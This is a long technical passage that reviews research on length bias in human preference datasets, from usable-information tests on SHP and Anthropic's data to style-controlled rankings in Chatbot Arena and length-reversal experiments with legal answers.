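Zhang and colleagues describe exclusivity as strictly stronger than sufficiency, so length should pass the sufficiency test whenever it passes the exclusivity test. The dataset of explanations and quick facts is a counterexample. When the lengths are made equal, nothing predicts the label, so length passes the exclusivity test. But knowing the prompt type as well as the length saves 0.28 bits, so length fails the sufficiency test. Length also passes the necessity test in that dataset but fails the applicability test, although Zhang and colleagues call necessity the stronger of the two. It's therefore safer to run each test than to infer one result from another.

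Repeating the shorter response is a crude way to control for length, because a model can detect the repetition and infer which response was originally shorter. If it does, the equal-length pair still contains some information about length, which makes both the exclusivity and necessity tests harder to pass.

Zhang and colleagues allow a tolerance of 0.01 bits, which they say users can adjust, because an estimate can land slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. Always picking the longer response saves 0.01 bits if the longer response wins 55.9% of the time. On WebGPT it wins 55.7% of the time, so that rule would narrowly fail the applicability test.

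### What can go wrong with the estimate

The definitions refer to the best predictor in a family, but training only finds a reasonably good one, so a trained model's expected loss is at or above the family's minimum. The text will seem to add less than it does if the copy with both inputs is undertrained, and more than it does if the length-only copy is undertrained.

One way to check whether there is enough training data is to repeat the estimate on increasingly large portions of it and see whether the result levels off. For SNLI, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* reports that 80% of the training data gave about the same estimate as all of it. Levelling off means that more data of the same kind probably wouldn't change the estimate much, but it doesn't prove that the model has found the best predictor.

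Training for too long causes a different problem by lowering the estimates of usable information. After ten epochs (passes through the data) on SNLI, models were nearly as accurate as at their peak, but the estimates had dropped to their lowest point. The decline barely showed in accuracy because the models' probabilities got worse well before their predictions did.

Overconfidence can be very costly when labels are noisy. A model that gets 60% of labels right and always gives its choice a probability of 0.60 has a loss of 0.97 bits. If it makes the same choices with a probability of 0.80, its loss is

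$$-0.6 \log_2 0.8 - 0.4 \log_2 0.2 \approx 1.12 \text{ bits}$$

which is worse than a coin flip. The usual correction is temperature scaling: divide the score gap between the two labels by a constant, chosen to minimise loss on the validation set. Here a constant of about 3.4 brings 0.80 back to 0.60. Every copy needs this correction, since fixing only one would distort the comparison.

Truncation can distort a study of length. Many small language models are run with inputs of at most 512 tokens, and software often cuts off the excess without warning. If it cuts off the ends of long responses, the model loses content and a clue to their length. Adding the length restores that clue, so length appears more useful than it would to a model with the full text. It's better to shorten the prompt, keep both responses whole, and leave out any pair that still doesn't fit. All four copies must use the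 same remaining pairs, and the results won't apply to the very long responses left out.

Random seeds affect the starting weights of any new layers and the order of the training examples. When savings are only a few hundredths of a bit, one lucky run can change the result of a test, so each copy should be trained several times. Another useful control is to keep each pair's length and label but replace its text with that of another pair. The text should then add nothing beyond length, and any remaining saving indicates how far noise alone can move the estimate.

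The last source of error is the size of the test set. Let $d_i$ be the pointwise saving for test pair $i$, and $s$ the standard deviation of those savings across $n$ pairs. The standard error of their average is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the average is 0.060 bits and the standard deviation is 0.4. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is 0.013 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.035 to 0.085, so the text clearly adds more than 0.01 bits. With 100 pairs, the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.138, which includes zero, so the test can't show whether the text adds anything. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 bits would take about 6,100 pairs at the same standard deviation.

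This calculation uses the difference in loss on each pair. That is more precise than treating the two average losses as independent, because both copies tend to have high loss on the same pairs. It also assumes that the pairs are independent. If many share a prompt, resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs gives a better estimate of the error. The interval covers only the choice of test pairs, so variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

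Xu and colleagues prove a more general bound on the estimation error, but it is too loose to help at this scale. It has one term for the complexity of the model family and another for the sample size. If log probabilities stay within five bits of zero, the sample-size term alone is 0.27 bits for 10,000 pairs at 95% confidence, more than four times the saving in the example. The bound implies that the estimate converges for families of limited complexity, but researchers can use the standard error to judge whether a particular result is distinguishable from noise.

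### Counting the cost of learning

Usable information measures how well a model family can predict the labels after training, regardless of how many examples it needed. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) uses a measure that also depends on how quickly the model learns. In the paper's thought experiment, a sender transmits all the labels in a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. Both start with the same untrained model. Sending each label takes as many bits as the model's log loss on it, and both sides then train on that label, so later labels take fewer bits. The total number of bits is the description length of the labels. A feature is useful if including it makes the total smaller.

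Retraining after every label would be far too slow, so Perez and colleagues send the labels in nine blocks of increasing size, starting with 64 labels, and retrain between blocks. They shuffle the examples and average over five random seeds. To study length bias, a researcher would compare the description length when the only input is the response's length with the description length when the input also includes the text.

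The two measures can give different results. Suppose one feature reduces the loss from 1 bit to 0.9 after 100 labels, while another needs 5,000 labels for the same reduction. Both provide 0.10 bits of usable information, but over 10,000 labels the first gives a description length of 9,010 bits and the second 9,500. Perez and colleagues saw a similar effect in a question-answering dataset, where breaking questions into simpler ones helped most while the model was still learning and less once it had seen all the data. Earlier studies, which looked only at final performance, had found little benefit.

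Usable information is the more direct measure of whether preference labels hold anything beyond length, because it doesn't penalise substance for being slow to learn. Description length is better for predicting what a reward model will learn from a small dataset. Since response length is easier to learn than correctness, a model trained on a few hundred pairs could learn the length preference and little else.

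## What the test found in two preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran all five length tests on SHP, and the applicability and sufficiency tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters that Google released in 2019, as the model family. They measured length in words and trained the model to output which of two responses people preferred.

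| Dataset | Test | Estimate (bits) | Result | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Viability | 0.117 | Pass | T5-base can learn something from the text |
| SHP | Applicability | 0.066 | Pass | It can learn something from length alone |
| SHP | Sufficiency | 0.069 | Fail | The text still helps once length is known |
| SHP | Exclusivity | 0.031 | Fail | The text still helps when both responses are equally long |
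| SHP | Necessity | 0.073 | Pass | The original pair adds something to the equal-length pair |
| Anthropic | Applicability | 0.037 | Pass | T5-base can learn something from length alone |
| Anthropic | Sufficiency | 0.079 | Fail | The text still helps once length is known |

In both datasets, then, length predicts some of the labels but doesn't account for everything that a small language model can learn about them.

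Zhang and colleagues also measured how rare the words in a comment were, expecting people to care about this. They used word frequencies from the Brown Corpus, a 1960s collection of American English. Rarity provided only 0.006 bits of usable information about SHP's labels, which is below the 0.01 threshold, while length provided eleven times as much.

The 0.117 bits in SHP's text correspond to an accuracy of at most about 70%. A calibrated model would reach that limit if it were equally confident about every pair, since $1 - H(0.70) \approx 0.119$. If its confidence varied, the same number of bits would correspond to a lower accuracy. By the same calculation, length alone would give at most 65% accuracy on SHP and 61% on Anthropic's data.

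### How much of the information lies beyond length

By the chain rule, the applicability and sufficiency figures add up to what the text and the length provide together.

| | SHP | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Text, given length | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Text and length together | 0.135 | 0.116 |
| Share beyond length | 51% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues report the first two rows. The last two are calculations from their figures and don't appear in the paper. About half of what T5-base can learn about SHP's labels, and about two thirds of what it can learn about Anthropic's, is information that length doesn't provide.

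These are shares of a small total. Each label starts with one bit of uncertainty, and about 0.87 bits remain in SHP and 0.88 in Anthropic's data even when T5-base has both inputs. The remaining uncertainty may be noise, or it may reflect information that a better model could use.

Some of what a model learns beyond length may not be substance. On a sample of pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Using the researchers' choices to predict the workers', with constant confidence, would save 0.05 bits, less than half of what T5-base saves. A small model trained on thousands of the workers' choices can apparently predict them better than careful readers using only their own judgment. Some of what it learned is therefore probably the workers' habits rather than quality that any careful reader would recognise.

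Zhang and colleagues conclude from SHP's higher applicability figure that length is a bigger artifact in web data than in crowdsourced data. Two datasets are weak evidence for that, and these two also differ in who wrote the responses (people or language models), how people judged them and how long they can be. SHP's longest examples run to about 10,100 tokens and Anthropic's to about 1,500, so length differences can be larger in SHP. On Stack Exchange, where the labels also come from upvotes, always picking the longer answer saves only 0.027 bits, less than the 0.037 for Anthropic's data, although a fitted curve might save more.

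### Checking the figures against one another

The five SHP figures come from overlapping sets of trained models, which makes it possible to check whether they are consistent.

Text and length together save 0.135 bits, and text alone saves 0.117. Length therefore adds 0.018 bits for a model that already has the text:

$$\underbrace{0.117}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{0.018}_{\text{length, given text}} = 0.135$$

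A model that could count perfectly would gain nothing from being given the length, so T5-base apparently doesn't fully recover length from the text. Subtracting length's 0.066 bits from the text's 0.117 would have put the text's information beyond length at 0.051 bits instead of 0.069.

Oprea and Bâra found a similar effect on Anthropic's data, with the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons mixed together. Their text-only reward model ranked 72% of the test pairs correctly, and a version that also received the response length as a number ranked 75% correctly. With 8,550 test pairs, a gain of three points is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of pairs. But the version with length also had extra trainable weights, including some that combined length with its representation of the text, and these could also explain the gain.

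The other SHP check fails. The exclusivity figure is what T5-base learns from the equal-length pair, and the necessity figure is what the original pair adds to it. Their sum is what the two versions provide together:

$$\underbrace{0.031}_{\text{equal-length pair}} + \underbrace{0.073}_{\text{original pair, given that}} = 0.104$$

But the original pair alone saves 0.117 bits. Under optional ignorance, the true values can't show this pattern, because a model that receives both versions can ignore the equal-length one and do just as well as with the original alone. So the estimates must be off by at least 0.013 bits, more than the 0.01 threshold for passing a test.

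If all the tests used the same trained copies, the losses for the empty input and the equal-length pair cancel out of the comparison. The error then comes from the copy with both versions of the pair having a loss 0.013 bits higher than the copy with the original alone.

A problem in training seems a more likely reason than an unlucky test set. SHP's test split has 18,409 pairs, so if the difference in loss between the two copies has a standard deviation of 0.4 bits across pairs, the standard error is only 0.003 bits, though the true figure is larger because many pairs share a comment. Input length is an obvious possible cause of a training problem. A 100-word post with comments of 150 and 50 words makes a 300-word input, and adding two 150-word comments brings it to 600 words, or roughly 800 tokens. Stanford found that related models didn't converge when trained on SHP with inputs longer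 than 512 tokens.

The data checklist paper and its appendix don't mention truncation, random seeds or error bars. If comments were truncated, that could also explain the 0.018 bits that length adds to the text, because the truncated text wouldn't show a comment's full length.

### Which verdicts survive

The 0.01-bit threshold is too fine for these estimates because the known error is 0.013 bits. Raising the threshold to 0.03 bits would not change any verdict, though the exclusivity verdict would hold by only 0.001 bits. The most important finding is that the text adds information beyond length. The estimates supporting it are 0.069 and 0.079 bits, five or six times the known error.

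The shares are less certain than the test's conclusions. If the loss for length alone were off by up to 0.013 bits in either direction, the share beyond length could be anywhere from 41% to 61% in SHP and from 57% to 79% in Anthropic's data. "About half" for SHP and "about two thirds" for Anthropic's data are reasonable summaries, but the ranges overlap, so it isn't certain that the text matters relatively more in Anthropic's data.

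Label leakage could have undermined all of these results. Zhang and colleagues describe their length feature as the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected responses. A model given that number along with the text could have worked out the label.

Their results show that this probably didn't happen. SHP lists the two comments in random order, so the leak would have put the applicability figure close to zero instead of 0.066 and the sufficiency figure far above 0.069. If the chosen response had always come first, every figure would have been close to zero. The reported numbers fit a difference calculated as A minus B. The description probably refers to how the paper plots the results, with one axis showing how many more words the preferred comment has than the other.

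That plot shows the pointwise values for individual SHP pairs. When one comment is much longer than the other, length alone tends to predict the preference correctly, and the text adds almost nothing. This is partly automatic, because when length already predicts well, there is little loss left for the text to reduce.

### What happens when the shorter response repeats

In the equal-length pairs, the repetition can reveal which comment was originally shorter, and that could account for the whole exclusivity figure. If the longer comment won 60% of SHP's pairs, knowing only which one was longer would save 0.029 bits, close to the 0.031 bits the test found. So the exclusivity failure doesn't show by itself that the text contains anything besides length. The sufficiency test also supports the conclusion that it does, without altering the comments.

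In the necessity test, T5-base saved 0.073 bits when it received the original pair as well as the equal-length one. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that some information exists only in the relative lengths. The clue left by repetition makes the test harder to pass, which strengthens the result. But the original pair also restores normal text. People don't write comments that start over several times, so T5-base may process them poorly, and some of the saving may come from the normal text rather than the lengths.

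The figures give some sign of this. When T5-base was given the length, the text added 0.069 bits, yet the equal-length pair provided only 0.031 bits in total, although it contained every word of both comments. The model may have processed the text poorly, or the input may have been truncated. The gap may also come from length preferences that depend on the prompt, which a model can't apply without the lengths. Pairs whose responses are already about equally long would make a cleaner test because they wouldn't need to be altered.

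### What Reddit votes measure

SHP's labels come from comparing the vote totals of two Reddit comments. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two responses side by side, but a Reddit user might vote for one comment without reading the other, and different people may have voted on each.

Stanford selected the pairs in SHP so that the preferred comment is always the later one (apart from ties). Anything that predicts which comment came later therefore also predicts the label, which makes any effect of length even harder to interpret.

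Longer comments may well tend to be posted later, because they take longer to write. Suppose voters ignore length, and the longer of two comments is the later one 60% of the time. If the selection then keeps only pairs in which the later comment won, the longer comment wins 60% of those pairs. Length alone would provide 0.03 bits of information about which comment won, nearly half of the 0.066 bits measured with T5-base.

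Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is in SHP. It could be reversed if later commenters tend to write less. Checking would require the pairs that the selection removed, because the later comment wins in every remaining pair. The text can also indicate when a comment was written. For example, "as others have said" suggests a late comment, so the phrase would count as information beyond length even though it has little to do with the answer's quality.

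The 18 communities may also differ in what they prefer. Zhang and colleagues broke down the results for word rarity by community and got values from −0.086 to 0.029 bits. Communities that call for specialist knowledge, such as those for science and car repair, were among the ones above the threshold. In the community at −0.086, a model trained on all of SHP made clearly worse predictions with word rarity than with no input, which suggests that the overall pattern didn't hold there. Zhang and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for length. If cooks and lawyers want different amounts of detail, part of the 0.069 bits beyond length may come from the text showing which community a question belongs to.

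### Training without the most unequal pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SHP's length differences affect a model trained on its labels. They removed every pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other. This left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs, so 45% of the data went. (The full dataset has about 385,000 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why they started with 199,000.)

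They then trained Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, making preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable relative to the starting model.

After training on the reduced data, the model wrote 56.6 words per response on average, compared with 108.8 after training on all 199,000 pairs. Its accuracy in telling preferred from rejected comments on unfiltered test data hardly changed. Preference accuracy fell by 0.11%, and reward accuracy stayed about the same.

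The drop in response length is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00017). Training on pairs with very unequal comments apparently makes a model write more. The information tests only measure what a model could learn from the labels, but here a model had learned to write longer responses from them.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the model kept everything else. Preference accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred comment a higher probability than the rejected one. A comment's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. At an average probability of 0.1 per token, a 50-token comment has a probability of $10^{-50}$ and a 100-token comment $10^{-100}$. The measure therefore tends to favour the shorter comment whatever the model has learned about quality, and could easily fail to show a loss of substance. Reward accuracy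 is more informative because it compares how much training raised the probability of each comment, which cancels much of the effect of length. The paper does not report reward accuracy for this experiment.

A comparison with 110,000 randomly chosen pairs would also have helped, since training on less data can change a model's responses for reasons unrelated to length. Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison when they filtered Anthropic's harmlessness data by pointwise usable information. Randomly cutting the data from 43,000 pairs to 35,000 lowered reward accuracy from 72.7% to 71.4%. If reward accuracy on SHP really held steady after a much deeper cut, the unequal pairs may have contributed little besides length. But one comment can appear in many SHP pairs, so SHP is more repetitive and may be able to lose more data without harm.

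The filter also removes pairs regardless of why one comment is longer. It removes pairs in which a rambling comment beat a concise one, but also pairs in which a full recipe beat "just google it". Nobody rated the 57-word responses for quality, so they may be concise or incomplete. The researchers also didn't repeat the applicability test on the remaining pairs, in which one comment can still have 190 words and the other 100.

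### Larger models and newer data

T5-base is very small by 2026 standards, and a larger model might detect errors or omissions that it misses. Stanford's results with FLAN-T5-XL, a related model with about three billion parameters, provide a rough check. That model reaches 72% to 73% accuracy on SHP from the text alone.

If that model is well calibrated, its 72% accuracy means it saves at least 0.145 bits, compared with T5-base's 0.117. Predicting from word counts shouldn't require a large model, so length alone presumably still provides about 0.066 bits. At least 0.079 bits would then come from something other than length. That is 54% of the 0.145, only slightly more than T5-base's 51%. The comparison is loose because the accuracy covers only examples that fit within 512 tokens and the model's calibration is unknown.

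Making the model larger seems to help only a little. On SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness data combined, Stanford's preference model got 72.0% of the test labels right with 780 million parameters and 72.8% with three billion. A larger model isn't always more accurate across different kinds of model either. Oprea and Bâra compared ten text-only models on Anthropic's data, and the best, with about 435 million parameters, got 72%, while a seven-billion-parameter model got 70%. All of these models are far worse at understanding text than today's leading models, so we can't tell from these results how well a current model would do.

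As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the length tests with a larger model or newer preference data. Zhang and colleagues used FLAN-T5-XL for one test on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, but that test was about GPT-4's quality scores, not length.

Newer ratings suggest that length still matters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length had a stronger association with people's ratings than any other feature tested. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points higher for lists and headings and 2.14 points lower for refusals and disclaimers. The researchers then used the weights from the first turn of each conversation to predict which of two later responses from the same model a person would prefer. They were right in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, which at constant confidence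 reduces log loss by less than 0.01 bits per pair compared with random guessing. Length was still positively associated with preference in those pairs, but its weight was only 1.84. Because the researchers used a list of features instead of the full text, they couldn't measure what the text adds once length is known.

Better data for repeating the test may already exist. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects choices that people made in the course of their work or studies. One of its sets has 23,498 answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, of which 7,103 won a bounty, a reward offered for a good answer. The set compares answers to the same question, and the person who offered the bounty normally decides who gets it. A bounty therefore usually reflects one reader's choice among the available answers, while SHP's labels come from vote totals.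 The set also doesn't need SHP's restriction to pairs in which the later answer won.

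## What the length part and the rest of human preferences consist of

Length accounts for about half of what T5-base can learn about SHP's labels and about a third of what it can learn about Anthropic's. A response may be long because it contains more of what the reader needs, so the length part isn't necessarily a preference for verbosity. Nor is the rest necessarily a preference for substance, since headings, a friendly tone or a compliment can also win a comparison.

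### Two ways for a longer response to win

Adding substance, such as a warning, an exception or a missing step, makes a response longer. A rater who wants the fuller answer therefore usually picks the longer one, even without caring about length, and in this case substance causes both the length and the choice.

Length can also sway the rater directly. A rater may take a long response as a sign of effort or knowledge and choose it without reading to the end, in which case filler would work as well as content.

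A baseline that predicts preferences from length alone gains equally whether raters prefer longer responses for their length or for the useful content they add. Suppose 200 people ask for instructions and each gets two responses. In half the pairs, only the longer response includes a step that the reader needs. In the other half, both include it and one just uses more words. Raters never consider length. They choose the complete response 90% of the time when only one is complete, and pick at random when both are. The baseline would still predict about 70% of their choices by always picking the longer response.

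| Which response has the needed step | Pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All pairs | 200 | 140 | 60 |

The longer response wins 70% of the time, so predicting from length alone saves 0.12 bits per label. A model that can also detect the missing step saves 0.53 bits in the first row and none in the second. That averages 0.27 bits, so the text adds 0.15 bits beyond length. All 0.27 bits come from the raters' preference for a complete answer, but controlling for length removes almost half of them.

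Filtering can remove even more. If the missing step causes the large length gap, then dropping the pairs that differ most in length, as Zhang and colleagues did with SHP, would leave only the second row, where the labels are random.

Now suppose the extra sentence is a compliment to the reader instead of a needed step, and the raters like compliments. Every count in the table stays the same, but the 0.15 bits beyond length now come from flattery. Usable information depends only on how well an input predicts the label, so it is the same in both cases. To learn what the remainder consists of, researchers have to identify which features of the text are associated with winning.

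### Features that predict choices at a given length

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for such features without deciding in advance which ones to look for. The datasets include Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena, PRISM and a later version of SHP.

They first turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a few recurring features. It had 32 features for each dataset and used about four of them for any one pair.

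The features start out as unnamed numbers. To describe each one, a language model read five pairs of responses in which the feature was strong and stated how the responses differed, for example "uses emojis". A second model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if its answers matched the feature's values well enough.

The last step was a logistic regression for each feature, with the length difference included as a control:

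$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair, $d$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The weight $\beta$ measures the feature's association with winning when the length difference is held fixed. Movva and colleagues converted $\beta$ into a change in win rate.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
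|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of usable guidance | +10 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Anthropic | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
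| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 |

(Community Alignment is a dataset in which one language model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values.)

Much of this is style. The formatting feature appears in 45% of Chatbot Arena's pairs, so it could affect a large share of the votes. Reddit users prefer encouragement to usable guidance, which suggests that some of the 0.069 bits the text adds in SHP come from tone.

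Other features look more like substance. In Community Alignment, a direct, on-topic answer raises the win rate by 36 points. Some features are hard to classify without reading the examples. In the same dataset, responses that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevance rather than environmentalism. The preference against uncertainty in Anthropic's data is also ambiguous. It may reflect a reasonable wish for an answer, but a model trained on it could learn to express unwarranted certainty.

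Together, the features explain much of what a reward model can predict. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model with three billion parameters averaged 0.766. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement.

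Some of the 67% may reflect length, however, because Movva and colleagues calculated the AUC from the features alone, without controlling for length. They did control for length when they estimated each feature's effect, and they note that features resembling length emerge as preferences when that control is missing.

They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may dominate those choices and embeddings probably don't capture it. So the method leaves out the clearest kind of substance. The features leave a third of the reward model's improvement unexplained, and that third could include subtler kinds of substance.

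Movva and colleagues don't claim that these features cause people's choices, but a reward model can learn them anyway, as an experiment with refusals showed. On Chatbot Arena, the refusal feature is often strong when one response declines a harmful request and the other complies, and voters mostly prefer the one that complies. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. It scored 46.2% on the safety part of a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, and the two models' scores on the other parts were nearly the same.

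### Separating length from quality in Chatbot Arena's votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has to deal with length because its votes determine a public ranking. A chatbot might rank highly for giving better answers or for giving longer ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which the research organisation LMSYS (2024) published that August, added style to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the ranking:

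$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Each chatbot has a strength $\beta$, and $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, measured by length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The weights $\gamma$ are the same for every chatbot. The length entry in $z$ is based on the difference in length divided by the combined length.

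Length had by far the largest weight of the four style features. When the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the regression. Length still had a weight of 0.238, while every other feature's weight was between -0.05 and 0.05. Arena still maintained a style-controlled text ranking in 2026 (andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*). Since July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also used reward models based on millions of its users' preferences to rank models. Those reward models could also learn any preference for length in the votes.

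The regression can attribute the effect of quality to length. It gives each chatbot its own strength, so the length weight comes mainly from how results change when the length gap between the same two chatbots varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a chatbot writes more when a question needs an explanation, and wins because of the explanation. The length weight then rises even though no voter cared about length, and the correction takes points away from every chatbot that writes long answers, including those whose extra words were useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning on a hard question, which may make an answer both longer and better.

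One remedy is to measure part of each response's quality and include it in the regression. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did this with 115,396 Arena votes in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. An AI model scored the factual accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. Their regression includes this score, thirteen text features (including length, formatting, tone and ease of reading) and a separate strength for each chatbot. It also allows preferences to vary between users and between prompts.

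With all of this held constant, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time for the average user and prompt. Length is on a logarithmic scale, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 81 and 1,700 tokens, so one standard deviation probably means a response about three times as long, which makes the effect modest. The win rate rises to 66% when one of three scores that summarise the prompt is one standard deviation higher. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that only 9% of users prefer shorter responses.

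Accuracy matters more: a response that scores 7 for accuracy beats an otherwise similar one that scores 3 about 73% of the time. But a perfectly accurate response can still leave out a step that the reader needs, and its score may not reflect the omission. The scores also contain errors. When the researchers sorted the responses into three levels of accuracy, a second AI judge agreed with the first on an estimated 81%. The 60% may therefore include completeness, and some accuracy that the first judge missed, as well as any direct influence of length.

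### What raters think they see in a longer response

In each conversation in the PRISM data, up to four chatbots answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares answers within conversations, so differences between prompts or between generous and strict raters can't explain the results. Length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Relevance to the prompt, estimated by comparing embeddings, came second at 3.69.

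The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in ratings within a conversation they could explain with their twelve features, which they divided into two groups. Seven stood for qualities that participants had rated for importance in a survey, such as relevance and coherence. The other five were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

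| What the regression includes | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which chatbot answered, and the answer's position | 19.5% |
| The same, plus the seven survey features | 22.6% |
| The same, plus the five other features | 23.1% |
| The same, plus all twelve features | 25.6% |

The group that includes length adds 3.6 percentage points by itself and 3.0 when the survey features are already present, so the two groups overlap very little. These figures don't separate length from the four features grouped with it. The first row also includes some of length's influence, because some chatbots usually write more than others.

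After each conversation, participants rated the qualities of the answer they had chosen. They rated longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, but the density of numbers and capitalised words, a rough measure of the density of facts, had almost no association with perceived factuality. Participants may have noticed real content, since a longer answer contains more facts at the same density, or they may have mistaken length for knowledge. The median answer was only 57 words long, so one more sentence could easily have been useful.

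Some of the preference for longer answers is deliberate. In written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating their other conversations. This link would be unexpected if length affected ratings only by creating an impression of effort that people didn't notice.

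### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer responses contain more information. They divide the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that a judge accepts the response. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of insults, and doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

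In a test of the division between the length part and the rest of preferences, GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark under different prompts. GPT-4 also judged each answer against an ordinary GPT-4 answer, so ordinary answers score 50%.

The first experiment changed desirability and kept information mass about the same. Pasting an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers with contradictions, faulty logic, insults or unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. Prompts that asked for logical or relevant answers raised the win rate. The second experiment changed information mass, and concise answers won 16% of the time while detailed ones won 66%.

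The tripled answers show that length alone isn't enough to make this judge prefer an answer. But any reader would notice an answer that starts over twice, and padding is usually harder to spot.

More information didn't always help either. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers within five ranges of length.

| Average length (words) | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
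| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Information mass was still rising in the last row, so they attribute the decline to lower desirability, such as reduced consistency. But desirability is defined as the chance that the judge accepts a response, so a response that loses despite containing plenty of information can always be called less desirable afterwards, which is a weakness in the scheme. Entropy also counts information whether or not the reader needs it. The experiments don't test whether the two parts add together, as the formula assumes.

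Hu and colleagues also had 25 people from the technology industry compare answers. They chose concise answers over ordinary ones 10.8% of the time and detailed answers over ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, a gap of 51 points. When the competing answers were from the same length range, the rates were 29.6% and 56.0%, and the gap shrank by about half, to 26 points. This result can't show whether the judges responded to length or content, because a longer competing answer usually contains more information too.

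Hu and colleagues' main experiments measure GPT-4's preferences, and the team lists GPT-4's use as both writer and judge among the study's limitations. AI judges may not share people's taste in length. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices with Reddit votes in a community for academics. The users tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. However, GPT-5.1 agreed with the users on only about 30% of the pairs from this community and a legal advice community. Random choices would match the votes about half the time, so reversed labels may have produced some of the contrast.

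### Reversing which legal answer is longer

In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers compared pairs of answers to realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, under instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. The answer written to the higher standard counts as the better one, and it was nearly always longer, so a regression can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length.

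The researchers therefore changed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new answer at the lower standard, longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the old lower-standard answer had 1,000, the new one would have about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these altered pairs, whose original versions they had already judged.

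| Excellent answer compared with | Judgments | Excellent answer chosen, original lengths | Excellent answer chosen, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both kinds together | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

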